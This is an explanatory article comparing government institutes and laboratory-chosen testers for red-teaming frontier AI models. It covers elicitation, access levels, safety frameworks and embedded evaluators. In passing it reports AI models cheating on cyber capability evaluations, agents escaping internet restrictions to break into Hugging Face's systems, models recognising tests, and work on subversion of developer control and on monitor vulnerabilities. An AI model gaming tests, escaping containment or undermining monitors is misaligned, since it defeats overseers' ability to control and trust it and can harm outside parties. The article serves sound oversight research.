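# Who should red-team frontier AI models: government institutes or the laboratories and their chosen testers?

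## What is red teaming, and who can do it?

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. In AI, testers try to make a model fail or do harm. They may ask it for help with a weapon, try to talk it out of a refusal, or give it tools and watch how it uses them. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have long paid people to break into their own networks. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because nobody knows in advance everything a new one can do.

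Several kinds of organisation red-team frontier models before release. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their own teams and also hire or invite outsiders. Some governments have set up institutes that do similar work. The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

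### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The wording matches a 2023 US executive order, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes at greater length. The order added that dedicated "red teams" usually do the work, and that the flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

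Official definitions vary, though. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude in-house teams. Most people in the field use the term more loosely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on the scope of the practice or how to assess it, and that some suspect it is sometimes done more for show than for protection.

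Evaluation is a wider term than red teaming and covers any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, adversarial or not. In UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, red teaming is one technique among several. Automated question sets first test the model broadly but shallowly, and experts then spend time on the areas where the results suggest a closer look. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas a red teamer adapts to the model's answers. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that red teaming can be automated too, with software generating the attacks, and that organisers can open a red-teaming exercise to the general public.

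An audit checks a company's claims, practices or models against stated requirements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit can use both, and it can examine board minutes, security practices and staff interviews that no red teamer would look at. Red teaming can be part of an audit, and Brundage and colleagues think it should be, at least for misuse and security. They cite penetration testing, in which hired experts break into a company's systems and can find serious weaknesses that even well-qualified in-house security teams have missed.

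### A test campaign from start to finish

A red-teaming campaign starts with the choice of a threat. Red teamers often aim to cover every way a model might do harm, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls coverage, but outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. The threat also has to be specific, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. The first step in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, is for the developer to turn its policies into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, ideally with a description of the attackers the developer has in mind.

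The testers then need access to the model, which only the developer can give before release. Testers call this pre-deployment access. Government institutes have obtained it largely through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to sign them. The terms of access also cover how the test is run. In 2026, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The issues it listed included how to agree on scope, when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to isolate and monitor the test, and when to stop it.

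Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or it may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on compute changed the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. So a tester with a small budget can report in good faith that a model is weaker than it is.

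Refusals cause the same problem, so people testing capability often ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has minimal safeguards and will attempt whatever they ask. If they have to use the ordinary version, they can correct for refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI detected refusals on some tests and counted them as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound on what the model could have done.

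Attacking a model's safeguards is a separate job from testing its capabilities. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testing them requires the version that the developer intends to release, with all the safeguards switched on. A capability test on that version may show only that the model refused, while tests on a model without safeguards can't show how well the final product will resist attack.

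A model's capabilities can differ greatly from what its safeguards let an ordinary user do, as GPT-6 Astra shows. According to the OpenAI assessment described in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools, find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An ordinary user cannot get it to do this simply by asking, because the safeguards prevent it. Judging the risk requires testing the model both with and without safeguards, and testers sometimes get the access to do both. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave AISI test models without guardrails and non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems between May and August 2025, for work that focused on biological misuse.

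Someone then has to judge the findings, often by the developer's own criteria. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". They also need to check the scores. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

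A test that finds no harm is harder to interpret than one that does. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, then the probability that *n* attempts all find no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, *n* harmless attempts therefore rule out only harm rates above about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for a thousand attempts. If the true rate is one in a million, a thousand attempts will find no harm 99.9% of the time, but a product with many millions of users will still produce the harm.

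Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, generalizes this limit. Above a certain harm rate, finding no failures on a modest benchmark is strong evidence that a model is safe, stronger than a single reproduced failure would be that it is unsafe. Below that rate, no passive benchmark of feasible size is enough. The boundary falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so reaching a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Kaur checked eight existing evaluation suites against this boundary and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. By Kaur's analysis, skilled attackers can improve on repeated testing only to the extent that their methods expose the harm more often in an unsafe model than in a safe one.

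After judgment come the report and the repairs. Testers report to the developer, and the public usually learns of the work through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks. OpenAI's preparation of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows the cycle. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with biosafety-relevant PhDs submitted 110 attack attempts, that 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. (Sixteen in 110 is not a failure rate for normal use, since these were experts trying to break the system.)

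Fixes need testing too, because a patch that blocks the reported attack may not stop a close variant. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a continuing programme of internal and external attacks followed by repairs. AISI's principles also call for regular reassessment after release, since attackers keep learning. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems, so safeguards that had held up in earlier tests needed testing again.

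### How much the tester can see

Testers with black-box access send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers a view of all the internals, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the model computes as it runs).

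Black-box access is enough to prove that an attack works, but it is much less useful for explaining why one failed. A tester who can read the model's reasoning may be able to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, decided to refuse, or recognised the test. According to VentureBeat, AISI had this kind of grey-box access to ChatGPT Agent.

Being able to see inside a model is different from having a version without safeguards, known as a helpful-only model. Brundage and colleagues classify helpful-only models as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, documentation, logs and permission to train the model further. A tester might see only the outputs of a helpful-only model, or might read the internal reasoning of a model with all its safeguards in place. So saying that a tester had "deep access" is unclear unless the kind of access is specified.

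### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ mainly in who picks them. A laboratory's in-house testers are its own employees. They know the product and can start early, with whatever internal access the laboratory allows, but the laboratory also wants to release the model.

The laboratory can instead choose outsiders, who are called contracted testers if it pays them. A third-party evaluator is any outside body that tests or reviews models, paid or not. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator that works inside the laboratory with access close to an employee's. Testers chosen by the laboratory have a reason to be lenient, since they would like to be chosen again. Even unpaid testers depend on the laboratory for access to a model that is not yet public.

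A government institute has no client to please in that sense. Its staff can hold security clearances, and it answers to the public, but public bodies tend to be slow to move money and people. A publicly appointed tester, also called an independent verification organization in AI policy, is a private body that the government, rather than the laboratory, selects or licenses. The nearest established case that Brundage and colleagues describe is the European Union's system of "notified bodies", accredited outside assessors who must review and test certain high-risk products. The two are only loosely similar, because the manufacturer chooses which notified body to use.

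*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) bases the four types and their traits largely on research on auditing in other industries. The traits are tendencies that actual organisations don't always follow. Many publicly appointed auditors, for instance, have conflicts of interest, sometimes because they also sell consulting.

### Central or distributed, public or private

Testing can be centralized or distributed, and the testers can be public or private. These are separate choices, and all four combinations exist somewhere, though people often treat "centralized" and "government-run" as the same thing. For frontier AI, centralized testing normally means that one public body sets the tests, runs them and judges the results for all developers. Distributed testing normally means that the laboratories' own teams and their chosen outsiders share the work.

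| | One body tests many developers' products | Several bodies share the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public | AISI puts models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its own cyber tasks | National AI institutes run joint testing exercises |
| Private | UL tests and certifies consumer products | OpenAI's outside experts attack ChatGPT Agent |

None of the examples is a pure case. AISI is one of several testers. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is a private organisation whose safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year, but it has competitors. Frontier AI has no real equivalent of UL. Brundage and colleagues propose a central non-profit modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors, but it would supervise the AI auditors who do the testing rather than test systems itself.

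### Designing, collecting and judging

Testing can also be divided by stage, with different bodies designing the test, running it and collecting the evidence, and judging what the evidence means. For example, a government institute could write a biological test that draws on classified knowledge, the laboratory's engineers could run it on their own machines, and a publicly appointed tester could decide whether the result is acceptable. AISI's principles for safeguards already allow a similar split, in which an outside party can either gather the evidence itself or assess what the developer has gathered.

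In the institutes' joint exercises, different participants have carried out different stages. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced who did what in three of these exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running a model. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

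The division affects how independent a tester can be. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that control over a test's design never gave more than partial independence without control over the computing power, funding and model access behind it. The sample is small and was classified from documents, but it is easy to see why this would happen. A body that writes a test but cannot run it has to accept the settings, compute budget and timetable of whoever can.

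## How do laboratories test their own models and choose outside testers?

Only a laboratory can design a test, run it and judge the result without asking anyone for access, because it owns the model and controls the computers. Outside testers mostly add to what the laboratory has already done. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the ones the company runs under its Preparedness Framework.

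### The in-house teams

The in-house teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for much the same dangers: whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it could carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could automate AI research or work against its developers. Each company responds to a worrying result according to its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, introduced the idea in 2023. An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a policy.

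Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

If OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critic on the Alignment Forum calls that exit condition circular and argues that outsiders would learn nothing even if the committee followed the process perfectly, because OpenAI has never published the standard. The complaint seems fair, since nobody outside a company can tell whether it ended a halt too soon if it only had to meet its own unpublished standard.

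Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying it out. In 2026 Anthropic also issued Risk Reports, dated February and August, which assess its models as of a certain date instead of one product at launch. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, the company must approve an argument that its safeguards are adequate before general release.

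Microsoft's AI Red Team tests other companies' models as well as Microsoft's own. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects developers' disclosures about outside testing. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. According to the post, the Microsoft team spent several weeks attacking the reasoning version of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts working on several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). This was outside testing for OpenAI, though Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor.

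In-house testing can start while a model is still in training. OpenAI, for instance, keeps records of misbehaviour that its monitors detect during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. These records matter because a model can develop a bad habit months before launch, and training can make it less visible by the time outsiders test the model. The in-house team can go back to earlier checkpoints to look for when the habit began. Until 2026, hardly anyone outside a laboratory could do this.

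### Claude Opus 4.6, from test to decision

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model could automate AI research, because such a model might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to check it. The model saturated most of the tests for this kind of autonomy, scoring so close to the maximum that they could no longer show whether it was slightly or far above the level they were built to detect.

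According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members to assess the risk of automated R&D. It concluded from the survey that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It then inferred that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development of any kind.

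Sixteen people is a small sample for such an important finding, and all of them worked for the company that wanted to release the model. However, people who do AI research with a model probably know more about where it fails than any outsider with a week's access.

Outside testers had little time to assess the model. According to miclchen, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, received a first checkpoint twelve days before launch and a second two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

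Anthropic went ahead with the release. METR's *Updates* page dates its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the model to 12 March, five weeks after launch, and its review of the section on automated research to 8 May, three months after launch. Reviews published that late could still improve Anthropic's next assessment, but they couldn't affect the decision to release this model.

The question came up again in August with Anthropic's new Risk Report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was narrow, since both sides thought the models were safe enough at the time. But it matters because a safety framework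 attaches duties to thresholds, so a company that is slow to notice it has crossed one will also be late in taking precautions.

### Experts, specialists and nonprofits

Laboratories have used individual experts longer than any other kind of outside tester. OpenAI began recruiting them to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. For GPT-4o, red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, finishing about six weeks after the model's launch in May. They tested snapshots at different stages of training and safeguard development. Laboratories usually recruit these experts for knowledge their own staff lack, as with the biosafety researchers who attacked ChatGPT Agent. The experts typically get a broad brief and try whatever occurs to them.

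Specialist organisations concentrate on one danger and bring their own tests. SecureBio, for example, ran its biology and biosecurity evaluations on two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, and it has also tested model versions without the usual safeguards. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, does the same kind of work on cyberattacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo among the outsiders that tested its o3 model, and said they received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

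METR and Apollo study behaviour that is not specific to one subject. METR is best known for estimating a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Apollo looks for signs that a model is covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, offensive cyber skills and planning for laboratory biology. OpenAI calls this kind of work open-ended because the outside teams use their own methods.

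These testers usually get little time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, seven with GPT-4.5, and two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. GPT-5 is a rare case that meets this standard, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release and spent three of those weeks testing. Many developers have disclosed no testing period, so the published figures may not be typical.

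### METR's account of its own role

METR is involved in nearly every part of this system, and people describe it as anything from a contractor to a regulator. By its own account, it studies the most capable AI agents to find out whether the companies building them are heading towards a loss of control. It publishes research and assessments to inform decisions by governments, companies and the public. It does not claim to make those decisions, and it has no power to stop a release. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models.

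METR has also resisted the word "auditor". It once clarified that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It hoped, among other things, to design evaluations that governments or other auditors could carry out.

METR's work has moved closer to auditing since then. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence and more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluators had received. METR now reviews how companies apply safety frameworks, a kind of policy it helped to invent. That history gives it expertise few others have, but may also make it slower to notice if the whole approach is wrong.

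### Why evaluators moved inside

Testing a finished model just before launch misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its public release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, as on the model itself. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently during the test.

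In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but an evaluator inside OpenAI might also have missed it.

The evidence that testers working inside a laboratory find vulnerabilities comes from smaller exercises. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety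 organisation, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in a similar way, and also found new vulnerabilities.

Conditions were worse for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

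| Evaluator and host | Team and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published October 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
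| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessment, starting with AI's effect on the pace of research |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developers' control |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making such access permanent in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei asked every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished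 models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considered this the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI development, and he committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which will include evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture's experience is mainly in helping businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic hopes it will bring that knowledge of practical use to the tests.

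In the same announcement, Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak directly to employees. Unlike outside testers, who see what a model does, they can also ask an engineer why the team turned off a monitor or whether anyone objected to a launch date. Anthropic conceded, though, that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

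The second arrangement started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic says it aims "to close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

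Two METR reviews of the August Risk Report show how much the terms of access can vary within a single organisation. On 20 October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had signed up before the new arrangement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review of the automated-research section, published on 5 November, was part of the new high-access work, for which Anthropic also shared extensive other non-public data. Only this second review questioned whether Anthropic had already passed its threshold. Because the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them can't show whether the better access was the reason.

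Although METR had a high level of access, both METR and Anthropic researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's matching commitment

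Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei on 12 September by also pledging to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

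Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo receives selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, flagged behaviour, and access to researchers who can explain the context.

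METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did in training, and set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, still preliminary, would test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the extra help.

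Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the most detailed public terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce expects privileged access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, including the reasoning the models write before they answer. It can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.

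Evaluators can question employees under these pilots, but limits on publication make this less useful. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Evaluators can use an engineer's candid remark to decide where to look, even when they can't quote it.

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that this access falls far short of the promised employee-level access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators and gave them worthwhile questions. Transluce, which had signed one of the agreements and had little reason to belittle it, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

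### The case for distributed testing

The first argument for leaving most testing to the laboratories and their chosen outsiders is timing. In-house teams work throughout training, and embedded evaluators are beginning to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models change faster than periodic reviews can follow. They also expect a standing arrangement to speed up investigations after an incident. The six days at OpenAI support this expectation, since evaluators already in place would not have had to negotiate access and learn the systems during a crisis.

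Knowledge of the product matters more as testing shifts from models to the systems around them. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring had to understand how it worked. It would be very hard to find the same flaws by sending questions to a model from outside. Evaluators on site can also examine sensitive material without taking it away, which gives the company better control over its security. Charnock and colleagues admit there is a risk that on-site evaluators will come across more trade secrets, some by accident.

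Private arrangements can be quick. Amodei and Altman made their pledges in September, and METR had a team working at Anthropic by mid-October and published its first assessment under the new terms on 5 November. Few public bodies could write the rules for such a scheme in that time, let alone staff it, though part of the speed comes from leaving the rules unwritten.

Variety may be the strongest argument for letting laboratories choose their own testers. OpenAI's four assessors will look inside the model, search its training history, stress-test its monitors and examine the company's own evaluations. Each method has blind spots, but probably not the same ones. If one central body had relied on the kind of autonomy tests that Opus 4.6 saturated, every laboratory's results would have stopped being informative at about the same time. The drawback is that results become hard to compare, because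 each company gets different tests from different people. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### The developer picks the questions and the testers

The main weakness of distributed testing is that the company under test controls so much of it. Companies' safety frameworks largely let them decide whether to involve outsiders at all. Anthropic's policy provides for outside testing "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's has similar wording, and OpenAI's commits the company to it "when available and feasible". Laws and regulations have started to limit this discretion. For example, the European code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

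The choice of questions is harder to regulate, and even an honest evaluator can miss a problem outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use, a priority explained by the Hugging Face break-in. But none of the four assignments is mainly about users who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so outside scrutiny of those dangers still depends on short tests before release. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but the agreement covers only that run.

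The developer also decides how to respond to evaluators' findings. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues would make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. They would also have the company explain any refusal of an evaluator's request for information.

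Gyges objects, more basically, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because the law put them there. This counts against Amodei's comparison with banking more than against METR, which claims only to publish evidence. Anthropic maintains that embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for the safety of its models. But if the evaluators have no power to insist and the company remains responsible for everything, the company still decides whether to release a model, as it did before they arrived.

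## How does the UK government test frontier models?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models with their developers' agreement. It can't stop a release, only advise the developers and ministers on what it finds. But no laboratory hired it, and it uses its own tests on models from several competing companies.

### From Bletchley Park to the prime minister's office

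Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. No government had set up such a body before. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since created similar bodies, often with British help.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also still studies whether models could escape human control and how chatbots affect their users.

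AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department. AISI then moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, oversees it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September.

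The institute can now raise concerns directly with the prime minister. On 30 November it published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

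### A research body, not a regulator

AISI can't order a company to hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a launch. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI's role is to build an evidence base to inform the government's decisions. When a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a hospital's network than for a tool that reads medical scans. The tool has an obvious regulator, but the general-purpose model poses a danger before anyone has chosen a use for it.

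The government once planned to go further. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), traces the plan to Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech. It later told MPs that it would also give AISI a legal basis in an Act of Parliament, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025, Clark, then a technology minister, was still telling Parliament that the government would bring forward AI legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

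By October 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that ministers had not used them.

Pressure for a law grew after AI agents broke out of several tests in the summer of 2026. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A month later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

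The government's response in October was narrower. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Those changes would protect essential services such as hospitals from AI-related risks and might cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but they would not give AISI a right to test unreleased models.

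*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The UK may yet legislate on pre-release testing, but as of early December 2026 the government had not committed to a bill requiring it.

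### Which developers have agreed to testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that let AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind and AISI have a research agreement, which they have since expanded. Microsoft joined in May 2026. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft and AISI will work on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and their safeguards, and will study how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. IT Pro also reported that Google and xAI had agreed to pre-deployment testing by AISI and its US counterpart.

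These agreements differ, and a promise of joint research is weaker than a promise to submit every new model. Still, AISI has had early access to some of the most capable models. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

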